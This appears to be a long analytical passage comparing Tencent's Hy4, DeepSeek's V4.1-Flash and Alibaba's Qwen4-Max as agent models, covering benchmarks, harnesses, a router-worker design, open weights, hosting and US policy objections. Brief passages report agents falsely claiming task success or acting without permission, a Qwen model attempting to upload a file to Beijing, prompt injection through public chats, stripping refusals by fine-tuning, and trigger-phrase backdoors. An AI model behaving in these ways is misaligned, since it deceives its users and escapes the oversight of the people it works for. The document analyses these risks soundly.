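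The formula for accumulating errors helps explain this jump. If each task took 100 independent steps, a success rate of 7.3 percent would mean errors in 2.6 percent of steps, and 54.4 percent would mean errors in 0.6 percent. V4.1-Flash's 74.2 percent would mean errors in 0.3 percent. Moderate progress on single steps can turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. DeepSeek changed the architecture, pre-training and reinforcement learning of V4.1-Flash together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

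The 1017 revision is a cleaner case because it changed only the model's weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 to 42.3 percent, according to a deployment guide for the vLLM serving software, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Tencent reported 44.4 percent for Hy4, but a gap of about two points is too small to favour Hy4, especially since each company reported its own result.

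If the revision's shorter output also means fewer steps, reliability should improve, because each step is another chance to fail. At 99 percent success per step, a job that shrinks from 100 steps to 80 succeeds 45 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. The same would apply to Qwen4-Max's token savings. But a model that saves tokens by thinking less before each step or by skipping checks could become less reliable.

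Tencent puts more weight on Hy4's improved instruction following, which matters in long jobs because instructions often apply throughout. If the user tells the agent at the start not to contact customers who have disputed an invoice, the rule still applies 90 steps later. An agent that stops following it may complete every remaining step without an error message and still do the job wrong. Hy4's practice in sandboxes should also give it experience of recovering from errors in real programs.

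Alibaba relies partly on the user for reliability, since its plugin for Qwen4-Max invites comments on a first version. In the formula, the user's review raises c, the share of errors that are repaired. This can work well for a slide deck, which the user will look at anyway, but it helps less with an overnight job that changes thousands of records.

### Company benchmarks and independent results

All of these results may make the models look better than they are, because the companies chose the tests. They can run a model on many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results, and they can also choose the harness and effort setting. Independent results partly justify this concern.

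DeepSeek's launch figures put V4.1-Flash level with Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, but the gap was wider in the user-judged task-completion ranking of Arena's November *Coding Index*. Claude Opus 5 came ninth there at its maximum setting, with 1,246 points. V4.1-Flash's 1017 revision, which should be better than the model DeepSeek launched in September, was outside the top 15, where the lowest score was 1,229. Hy4 and Qwen4-Max were also outside the top 15. The two tests have different tasks and judges, so DeepSeek's figure may well be accurate, but it wasn't a good guide to how often real users would confirm that a coding job was done.

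DeepSeek does better in other independent tests. In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* ("Chinese AI close behind the US"), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026) reported that the 1017 revision came second overall on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index and first among models with published weights. Artificial Analysis says the index combines three tests of finding and fixing security flaws in real software. DeepSeek can't have produced this result by choosing its own harness or publishing only its best scores. Even so, the revision succeeded in only 57 percent of the tasks.

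Artificial Analysis' better-known Intelligence Index is less useful for judging reliability. Version 5.0.1 combined nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, so a model can gain points by knowing more facts without becoming a more dependable agent. The firm also revises the index often. Park reported a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 26 October, one day before the firm introduced a new version, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* already lists version 5.0.2. Scores for Hy4, V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max are comparable only if they come from the same version.

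False reports of success are harder to judge from these rankings. Arena's separate Alignment Index counts cases where an agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't, acts without permission or attributes to the user something they didn't say. Arena introduced the index on 8 October, before the 1017 revision, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max came out, so its first results can't be used to compare them.

A company can test how reliable an agent is for its own work by running the same job repeatedly and checking every result. After ten successes in a row, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes about 60 runs without a failure. At the prices in the earlier 100-step example, those 60 runs would cost about $7 with V4.1-Flash off-peak, $50 with Hy4 and $135 with Qwen4-Max. Checking the results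 would probably cost more than the runs themselves with any of the three models.

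## The software and products built around the models

Any test of an agent also tests its harness. The harness in the invoice example mostly passed text back and forth. Commercial harnesses do much more, and Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba all offer them alongside their models.

### What a harness adds to a model

An article on the developer site Habr lists the layers an agent needs on top of a model's API, including session management, the agent loop, the assembly of prompts and tools, and permissions and sandboxing.

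In the invoice job, the harness can let the agent read the folder but make it ask before sending an email. The harness also saves the history so that the job can continue after a crash, and shortens the history before it outgrows the context window. If the provider's server doesn't respond, the harness sends the request again.

A harness can also divide work between agents. Suppose a second agent reads 40 invoices of 1,000 tokens each and returns only a short list of amounts. The main agent's history is then almost 40,000 tokens shorter than if it had read them itself. Over 50 more steps, it avoids rereading about 2 million tokens, although the second agent still has to process the invoices.

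These functions explain why the same model can score differently in two harnesses. If a model writes a malformed tool call in 0.5 percent of its steps, a harness that stops at the first one would lose 39 percent of 100-step jobs. A harness that lets the model retry once would lose only about 0.25 percent, if the retry is as likely to succeed as any other call. Harnesses also differ in how much of an error message they pass on, how long they let a command run, and whether they require the agent to check its work before finishing.

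Anthropic found that harness design substantially affected long coding jobs. One of its early harnesses used one agent to turn a specification into a task list and another to build the features one by one. A later version used three agents to plan, write and evaluate the code, and it produced complete applications in sessions lasting several hours. Arena's comparison of harnesses mainly showed differences in cost. The two findings are compatible because handing work from one session to the next matters more in longer jobs.

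### DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek released the first version of DeepSeek Harness on 13 August and a desktop app on 29 September, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). Users can ask DeepSeek Harness to organise files, analyse spreadsheets, make slides, research a question or write and test code. Developers can inspect a record of every tool call to see why a job failed. An experimental plugin runs tasks on a schedule, which DeepSeek demonstrates with a report that the agent writes every Friday at 17:00.

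The software is open source and designed so that everything is a plugin. DeepSeek says developers can replace the model, tools, storage, sandboxes, user interface and even the agent loop. A small core called Cordis loads and removes plugins and tracks which ones depend on others. Users who can't program can describe a plugin in the chat and let the agent write it. In DeepSeek's demonstration, the agent built, installed and checked a floating timer in 5 minutes and 24 seconds.

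According to noze's *DeepSeek Harness*, the project's documentation lists 56 services but marks only 26 as intended extension points. Another 29 are core services, including the log of each session and the register of available tools, and one has its own category. The connection to the model is an extension point and already has several versions, so a developer can run DeepSeek Harness with another company's model.

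About 60 percent of active users have made or installed at least one of the roughly 35,000 third-party plugins. DeepSeek plans an official marketplace and better security for them. Security deserves priority, because a plugin that replaces the sandbox could expose the user's files to mistaken commands.

DeepSeek developed its harness and model together. According to Yicai's launch report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek trained the model on different configurations of the harness. Such training teaches a model how its tools behave, what their error messages mean and when to use each one. The variety should also help it adapt to unfamiliar tools more easily than a model trained with only one fixed set. Even so, V4.1-Flash may work better in DeepSeek Harness than in Tencent's WorkBuddy, so a company should test it in the harness it plans to use.

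DeepSeek first published usage figures for DeepSeek Harness in early November. It counted 1.54 million daily users for 4 November, who consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day, compared with 271,000 users at the end of September. Both counts include only people who use DeepSeek's official API. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) presents them as weekly figures, but 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露* describes the November count as a single day's and the September count as a seven-day average.

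The growth was large in either case. Even if nobody had used the software at weekends, the average over the week of Wednesday 4 November would have been about 1.1 million, four times the September figure. However, the September average mostly covers days before the desktop app came out, so some of the growth probably comes from people who wouldn't have used the developer version.

The token count averages about 60 million per user per day, or nearly six of the 100-step jobs in the earlier cost example. An ordinary chat user would hardly use that many, so many of these users seem to be giving the agent long jobs.

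### How a router assigns work to other agents

The DeepSeek Harness team also created the router-and-worker design that 마 reported in November. The team calls the system a Super-agent in an article published on 31 October and reproduced in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026) ("DeepSeek releases a new agent architecture"). DeepSeek says the article discusses engineering ideas and does not describe a feature of the existing product. The company has released prototype code and uses an internal version in its own software development.

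According to the team, one person can usually keep track of only three to five active sessions. Putting all the work into one session keeps the information together, but the agent can do only one thing at a time and may confuse the details of different jobs. Separate sessions can run in parallel, but none of them knows what the others are doing, and the user gets replies from all of them. DeepSeek's solution is to let one agent, the router, keep the overview while others, the workers, do the jobs. If someone reports a software fault in a group chat, the system works like this:

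1. The message enters the system as an event. Emails, calendar reminders, comments on code and test results can also be events.
2. Ordinary program code discards events that fixed rules exclude, such as messages from groups the agent should ignore. A language model then judges whether the remaining events need action.
3. The router decides whether the message belongs to an existing job. If it doesn't, the router starts a worker and assigns it the fault.
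4. The worker investigates with a full set of tools and its own separate history. It also subscribes to the thread the message came from, which could be a chat topic, an email chain or the discussion of a code change.
5. Later messages in the thread go directly to the worker. The router can still see them but doesn't have to forward them.
6. The worker reports to the router, and the router replies to the person.

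The router never does the jobs itself and may not have a command-line tool. DeepSeek found that a fairly light model is often good enough for routing, while the workers usually need the strongest model available. A company could therefore use V4.1-Flash as the router and a more expensive model for the workers.

All new work passes through the router, so it could become a bottleneck. But if several events arrive while it is busy, its next call handles them together. The model reads the events in parallel and writes only a short decision for each, so a batch takes little longer than a single event. *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* (李, 2026) reports that batching reduced the time per decision from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds in DeepSeek's tests.

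The router's history can't contain the full record of every job, so the system gives each message, thread and worker an ID. When it shows the model one of these items, it includes the IDs of closely related ones. If a user mentions an old job, the router can go from the message to its thread, from the thread to the worker, and then to a related discussion. It loads short, relevant text immediately and cuts off long text, which the model can open later if needed.

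Workers can also start before anyone asks. *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI* (钱, 张 and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal DeepSeek policy under which an agent quietly tries to reproduce a reported fault. It submits a repair only if the fault is real and the solution is simple, and otherwise reports nothing. The agent loop runs in the cloud and a database stores its state, so jobs can continue when the user's computer is off. A separate watchdog program looks for agents stuck in a useless loop and tries to get them working again.

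DeepSeek tested the design in a simulated workplace with about 300 messages, about 20 of them requests for work, and ran each version five times. The Super-agent finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95 percent within 15.7. A single session that could call on helper agents needed 29.5 minutes to reach 95 percent. Each version had only about 100 tasks, so the 95 percent figures depend on the five or so slowest.

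The comparison also gives the new design an advantage, because the single agent had a neutral prompt and didn't use its helpers in any of the five runs. DeepSeek counts an ordinary team of agents as the same architecture if the prompt tells the lead agent to do nothing but assign work. Part of the time saved may therefore come from the instruction to delegate, which developers can give without building new software. The experiment also didn't assess the quality of real code, so it shows only that work can move through the system faster.

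Another test measured the effect of sending later messages directly to the workers. Without this shortcut, the router made about 30 percent more decisions, and the system read 31.8 million tokens from the cache instead of 23.2 million. The extra tokens would cost less than three cents at V4.1-Flash's off-peak rate and about $1.30 at the estimated rate for Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek's low price for cached input makes it affordable to keep a router running all day.

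The human supervisor has less to do in this design but also sees less of what happens. A wrong decision by the router can misdirect a whole job, and when an agent reads public group chats, many people can attempt prompt injection. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, an outside trial on 1 December, found clear gaps in human intervention options and permission controls. The trial's model calls cost only 3.99 yuan, so the missing controls are a bigger obstacle than the price for a company considering the prototype.

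### The products of Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent and Alibaba mainly reach users through finished products, several of which already had an audience before the new models came out.

| Product | Company | Main use | Models from this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | documents, slides and other office jobs | Hy4, V4.1-Flash |
| CodeBuddy | Tencent | writing and correcting software | Hy4, V4.1-Flash |
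| Yuanbao | Tencent | chat and everyday questions | Hy4 |
| Qwen Office | Alibaba | office jobs | Qwen4-Max |
| Qoder | Alibaba | writing and correcting software | Qwen4-Max |
| Qwen app | Alibaba | chat and everyday questions | Qwen4-Max |
| Token Plan | Alibaba | credits for calling models from other software | Qwen4-Max |

A WorkBuddy user describes the result they want and lets the agent work with files, commands and a browser. CodeBuddy does similar work inside a software project, while Yuanbao is closer to an ordinary chatbot.

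WorkBuddy's website had about 700,000 visits a day in June, the most of the 17 Chinese office agents ranked by the research firm Analysys. 김 noted that this was more than the next two products combined. One person can make several visits, and the figure covers only PCs, so it doesn't show whether WorkBuddy has more users than DeepSeek Harness.

Besides the Token Plan and the Qwen app, Alibaba offered Qwen4-Max Preview in Qwen Office, Qoder and Qwen Studio, according to 钛媒体's *Qwen4-Max预览版已首发上线阿里Token Plan*. Qwen Office resulted from a July plan to merge three Alibaba agent products, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun, under that name. Tencent similarly planned to move part of the team behind its QClaw agent to WorkBuddy, another of its agents. Both companies apparently concluded that overlapping agents confused customers or divided their staff.

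The Token Plan lets subscribers use Qwen4-Max in a harness of their choice, so Alibaba can earn money from developers who don't want Qoder or Qwen Office. These developers have to set up permissions and backups themselves, which the finished products largely do for their users.

### How far the companies are rivals

Tencent became DeepSeek's largest outside investor by putting about 10 billion yuan into the company's first funding round, which closed in June, according to Yicai's launch report. That sum would buy about 2 percent of DeepSeek at the 500 billion yuan valuation reported for a planned second round, but Tencent's share is probably larger because it presumably invested at a lower valuation. DeepSeek has not commented on the reports about a second round.

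Tencent and DeepSeek also work together. WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and the coding agent OpenCode were official partners for the launch of V4.1-Flash. Tencent AI called it an exclusive joint launch in China and offered a two-week discount. It praised the model and said that Tencent had its own models but open source was better than private. Because the weights are open, any exclusive arrangement could give Tencent only a short head start.

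Tencent benefits from offering V4.1-Flash in WorkBuddy because it doesn't always need to have the best model. Customers who prefer V4.1-Flash for some jobs can stay in WorkBuddy, and Tencent gains as a shareholder if DeepSeek grows. A second model also helps when Hy4's servers are full, as they were in early November. However, Tencent's model team learns less about how Hy4 performs when WorkBuddy gives jobs to V4.1-Flash.

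DeepSeek gets capital and access to office workers who might never install its own software. If WorkBuddy calls DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek gets paid for every token those workers use, but if Tencent runs the published weights on its own servers, DeepSeek may gain little from their use beyond publicity.

The partnership has become more awkward since September. At the joint launch, DeepSeek Harness was still mainly for developers. The desktop app that followed 19 days later does many of the same jobs as WorkBuddy, and DeepSeek now says it wants the harness to become the operating system of the agent era. Tencent wants people to start their work in WorkBuddy, so the two companies are competing to be the user's starting point. Hy4 and V4.1-Flash also compete for the same developers, although Tencent profits a little from either choice.

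DeepSeek has a financial reason to keep building its own product. If the 92 trillion tokens used each day had the same mix as in the 100-step example, they would bring in about $1.1 million a day at off-peak rates and twice that at peak rates. DeepSeek Harness users can switch to another model, but most people keep the default settings, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work well with them.

The word "rival" fits Alibaba better. It competes with Tencent for office workers and with DeepSeek for developers, and its strongest model is available only from Alibaba. Even so, a developer could connect Qwen4-Max to DeepSeek Harness. Alibaba would then be paid for the tokens, and DeepSeek would gain a user who doesn't appear in its published count.

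## Open and closed weights

A developer who connects Qwen4-Max to DeepSeek Harness still sends every request to Alibaba. DeepSeek and Tencent have published the weights of V4.1-Flash and Hy4, so a company can also run these models on its own servers, adapt them, keep one version indefinitely or buy access from another provider. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the licence, the hardware and how sensitive the agent's work is.

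### What a download contains

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes fully open-source models as those whose developers release the code, the training data and the weights. By that standard, V4.1-Flash and Hy4 are only open-weight models, although Tencent calls Hy4 open source.

According to DeepSeek's model card, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the download includes the weights, code for preparing prompts and running the model, and instructions for repeating the DeepSWE test. The card lists neither the training data nor the training code. Outsiders can therefore run and change the model, but they can't retrain it from scratch or search its training data for benchmark questions, private information or text planted to influence the model's behaviour.

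The test instructions still make DeepSeek's claims easier to check. According to the card, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 percent on DeepSWE with mini-swe-agent, the harness that the public leaderboard uses, so the score is easier to compare with those on the leaderboard. The model scored 72.6 percent in the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness and only 65.5 percent in OpenCode. Anyone with the hardware can repeat these runs on the same weights, which is impossible with Qwen4-Max.

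Companies can also fine-tune open weights on their own data. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about a congressional investigation. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

### Licences and release dates

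| Model | Weights released (2026) | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 September | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | MIT |
| Hy4 flash | 18 November | Tencent Hy License |
| Hy4 | 20 November | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | not released | none |

The first V4.1-Flash weights date from 9 September, a day before the model's general release, according to the vLLM guide *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Their MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Apache 2.0, which TechNode reported for the finished Hy4, gives much the same freedom and adds an explicit patent licence, but it requires anyone who passes on a modified version to mark the files they changed. Its copyright licence is also irrevocable, so Tencent could choose stricter terms for its next model but couldn't withdraw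 Hy4 from users who follow the licence.

The smaller model, Hy4 flash, has the less familiar licence. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) reported that it comes under Tencent's own Hy License. 凤凰网 reported that the licence lets developers run the model, fine-tune it and build applications with it. An older Tencent licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference collection of software licences, has additional commercial terms for companies with more than 100 million monthly users. The Hy4 flash licence may not contain that clause, but a large company should read it before assuming its terms match Apache 2.0.

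Alibaba has promised smaller open Qwen4 models but had apparently released none by early December. Only some earlier Qwen flagships had open weights, so Stan's contrast between them and the closed Qwen4-Max is only partly right. Alibaba published weights for Qwen3.8-Max in August, though without the hosted version's vision capability, but it had offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its top models of 2025, only through its own services.

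The open models below those two also had different licences. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B under Apache 2.0, while Qwen2.5-72B required a separate licence for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. Alibaba's earlier practice was therefore not consistently open, and Qwen4-Max is a return to it.

### The hardware for V4.1-Flash and Hy4

The memory that a model's weights need depends on the number of parameters P and the number of bits b that store each one:

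memory in bytes = P · b / 8

At eight bits per parameter, the 552 billion backbone parameters of V4.1-Flash would take up 552 GB and Hy4's 770 billion would take up 770 GB, not counting the KV cache. Tencent originally published the August preview of Hy4 at 16 bits, and Willison (2026) gave its size as 1.56 TB in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*. Tencent also offers an eight-bit version.

The estimate for V4.1-Flash is close to the real size only by coincidence. The vLLM deployment guide *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts the download at about 511 GB. DeepSeek stores most of the model's parameters in four bits, so they take up about 279 GB. The Engram lookup tables, which the 552 billion parameter count excludes, add 197 GB, and everything else takes up about 35 GB.

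The guide recommends at least 614 GB of memory, which leaves some room for the cache and other data. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB. Four GB200 chips have 768 GB, enough for V4.1-Flash but not quite enough for Hy4 at eight bits. Universities, cloud companies and large firms can buy or rent such machines, but very few individuals can.

V4.1-Flash can also run on four H200s if the server keeps the lookup tables in ordinary memory. According to the guide, this leaves space for about 20 million tokens of history, or 200 agents with 100,000 tokens each. Hy4 at eight bits would leave at most 358 GB free across eight chips. At the earlier rough estimate of 40 GB per million tokens, that is enough for about 90 such agents, fewer than half as many as V4.1-Flash could serve with half the chips.

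Self-hosting saves money only if a company keeps the server busy. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour per H200, the four chips for DeepSeek's model cost $240 a day, the same as 2,000 of the earlier 100-step jobs on DeepSeek's API at off-peak prices. The eight chips for Hy4 cost $480 a day, the same as about 570 jobs at Tencent's list price. DeepSeek's low API prices make self-hosting its model harder to justify as a way to save money.

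Even if Alibaba published Qwen4-Max's weights, few companies could host it. Its 2.7 trillion parameters, including the lookup table, would take up about 2.7 TB at eight bits and need three servers with eight H200s each.

### Hy4 flash on a desktop computer

Small companies and some individuals can host Hy4 flash themselves. It has 224 billion parameters, and 凤凰网 reported that about 63.5 billion of them belong to an Engram table like the one in V4.1-Flash. At its original precision, the model takes up about 440 GB. Tencent published quantized versions a week later, which store the parameters with fewer bits (TechNode, *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release*, 2026).

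One of these versions, Q3_K, takes up 145 GiB, and the smallest takes up 126 GiB, according to 凤凰网. Tencent ran Q3_K on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Since the file is larger than that, the computer presumably kept the lookup table on its drive. A Mac mini with 64 GB can also run the model, using software that loads parameters from the drive as needed.

Tencent reported almost no loss of quality from Q3_K. The score on DeepSWE v1.1 fell from 64.6 to 64.3 percent, a difference of less than one task out of 113, and Q3_K stayed within 0.4 points of the original on all four tests. These results don't cover the smallest version, which stores its parameters less precisely. The loss on DeepSWE v1.1 matters less than the original model's gap with V4.1-Flash, for which DeepSeek reported 74.2 percent on the same benchmark.

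Speed is a bigger problem for agents. In Tencent's test with 16,000 tokens of context on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, Hy4 flash processed 717 input tokens per second and generated 33 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the earlier 100-step job, with 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, would take about 55 minutes, not counting the time tools take to run. A history of 100,000 tokens would probably slow the model further.

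The same job costs about 7 cents on Tencent's API. Even with free electricity, a $4,000 computer would need to complete about 55,000 jobs to pay for itself, or almost six years of continuous work. The better reason to run Hy4 flash at home or in a small office is to keep documents off other companies' servers.

### A private server or a hosted service

The agent that chases unpaid invoices sends customers' names, debts and payment histories to the model at almost every step. With a hosted service, the provider receives all of this data. A company can keep the data in its own network by running Hy4 or V4.1-Flash itself, or it can choose a provider in a country whose laws it prefers. Besides the hosts of V4.1-Flash mentioned earlier, the American cloud company Vultr offers Hy4 preview.

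Running a model privately doesn't guarantee privacy if the model controls an agent. Stan reported that the Canadian company Cohere had tested an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in a sandbox and found that it tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Weights can't send anything themselves, but a model can output a command that sends data when the harness runs it. The attempt could have been a deliberate feature or a pattern learned from the training data, perhaps because many examples used the same upload service. The remedy in either case is to block all network addresses that the job doesn't need. A company can do this completely if it runs the model on its own server, but every request to Qwen4-Max has to leave the company's network.

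The other main advantage of a private server is control over the model version. If a company has tested its agent on 60 runs of the same job, the result applies only as long as the model stays the same. DeepSeek redirected V4-Pro API requests to V4.1-Flash, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it. DeepSeek still offers both the September weights and the 1017 revision of V4.1-Flash, so a company can test the revision and return to the older version if its agent gets worse.

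An agent can behave differently on the same weights if its settings change. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, "high" reasoning effort means 75 out of 100 in DeepSeek's API but 50 in vLLM. An agent moved from the API to a private vLLM server with the same "high" setting will therefore reason less and may perform worse. The company running the agent also has to keep its harness and serving software stable, or at least repeat its tests after an update.

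Hosting also takes skilled staff. The vLLM guide warns that on AMD chips, builds from before 13 October could crash the first time the server reused part of a stored history, which happens at every step of an agent's work. With a hosted service, the provider repairs such faults, replaces broken chips and handles surges in use, though customers may still have to wait at busy times.

For most small companies, a hosted service is the sensible choice unless they work with confidential records. A hospital or law firm has much more reason to pay for a private server. As a middle option, a company can buy V4.1-Flash from a provider that contractually agrees not to keep its data, and easily switch to another provider if the terms change.

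### Why the companies chose differently

Tencent describes the release of Hy4 as part of a commitment to responsible open-source AI. It also said it released the August preview to learn early from users what didn't work. The 16 days between Hy4's launch and the release of its weights gave Tencent's products a period of exclusivity, though Tencent may simply have needed the time to prepare the files and safety documents.

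Tencent loses relatively little money by releasing Hy4's weights, because it earns money from games, advertising and cloud services, and people who download the model may still use WorkBuddy. This is an inference from Tencent's business, and the company has not given this explanation itself.

DeepSeek depends more on its API, so competitors that host V4.1-Flash can take some of its revenue. But open weights also bring it partners and make the model familiar to developers. DeepSeek's low prices protect it too, because a competitor with less efficient servers would struggle to charge less for long. These motives are again plausible, but DeepSeek has not stated them.

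Alibaba most likely keeps Qwen4-Max's weights closed to prevent other providers from undercutting it, since it sells the model through its cloud and its own apps. Safety could be another reason, since Alibaba can watch for misuse on its own servers and block the accounts responsible. Government policy is also a possible reason. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The report doesn't connect this with Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba still sells the model through its API.

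### Safeguards against misuse

A provider that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and change its rules after an attack. It can do none of this for copies that people run from downloaded weights. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much either, because someone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

Tencent therefore tried to keep Hy4 from learning some skills at all. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that the company had filtered material on reverse engineering, penetration testing and developing exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into systems) from the training data. Tencent said it had limited the security data to defensive content. Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026) reported that Tencent also cited harmful biological research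 as a concern.

Filtering should survive later changes to the model better than refusals do. Removing a refusal gives an attacker access to any knowledge already in the model, while restoring missing knowledge requires suitable data and more training. But the protection is incomplete, because Hy4 programs well and an agent can look up attack methods on the web. Finding a flaw to repair it also takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The filter hinders defenders too, since security teams use penetration testing to find weaknesses before attackers do.

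Tencent promised system cards with the weights and published a safety evaluation card on 20 November. TechNode's report on the release mentioned the card but gave no results from it. To show that the filter works, Tencent would need to fine-tune Hy4 for attacks, test it, and compare it with a similar model trained on unfiltered data. A good result for the original weights alone would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with them. A useful biology test would measure how much more Hy4 helps a novice than a search engine does.

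DeepSeek published its model's scores on cyberattack-related tests as evidence of capability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model scored 88.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 84.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which concerns working exploits, it scored 15.3 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 percent for the older V4-Flash. The model card has no section on preventing misuse, although anyone may download the weights.

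Stan reported that Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's training data for finding and fixing flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills. Alibaba also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its method resembles Tencent's, but Alibaba also controls the servers, so it can still try to stop an attacker when the training fails.

### The House chairs' objections

On 20 November, the day Tencent released Hy4's weights, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Republican Andrew Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and Republican John Moolenaar chairs the select committee on China. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the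 companies used the models for customer service, programming and inventory.

The chairmen are mainly concerned about dependence. They compare the models with Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them, build them into other products and never disclose where they came from. The press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says in its title that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

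The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Downloaded weights run without their developer, so neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can switch them off remotely. Bot Mutiny points out that the committees' own report found no payments or contracts tying Airbnb or DoorDash to a Chinese developer. However, companies usually want newer models too, and these may not be downloadable. A company that built its agent on the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max can keep using that version, but to upgrade, it has to use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API or switch to another company's model.

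The chairmen also describe cheap open models as a state strategy. They say Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because of state investment and subsidised computing power, and that the terms become less generous once customers depend on the models. As evidence, the committees cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. V4.1-Flash's MIT licence and Hy4's Apache licence have no such condition, so this objection applies more to later versions than to the current ones.

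Another objection is that Chinese companies copied some of their models' abilities from American ones. According to the chairmen, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for training. If so, this objection applies to closed Chinese models as much as to open ones. Banning downloads would do little to stop the copying unless it also reduced the developers' income.

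The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September model from the Chinese company Zhipu as a security concern. An American AI developer found that the model could build complete exploits without help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, and the chairmen say that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither case involves Hy4, but the bank attacks show why DeepSeek's rising exploit scores matter.

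Supporters of open models usually reply that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what attackers could do with closed models and ordinary tools. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took this approach in 2024. It advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The South Korean attacks may be such evidence, but to know how much the open model contributed, investigators would have to establish whether the attacker could have carried them out with another tool.

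The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Open weights help because outsiders can study a model for as long as they like and isolate it from the internet, as Cohere did. But a developer could train a model to behave badly only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase, and testers might never try it. Without the training data, they can't rule this out. Closed models carry the same risk, and outsiders can examine them even less.

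The chairmen want the government and companies to track which models they run, share information about threats and punish the illicit copying of American models. They also recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models that can compete on price. In a July letter to DoorDash, they had acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for reasons including "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

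Much of the political dispute is about who makes open models rather than whether they should exist. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot, private companies in the United States could still use Chinese models in July, although some government departments had banned them. An American company that wants to sell to the government should make sure it can replace V4.1-Flash or Hy4 in its agents, which it can do by running its test jobs on a second model before it wins a contract.
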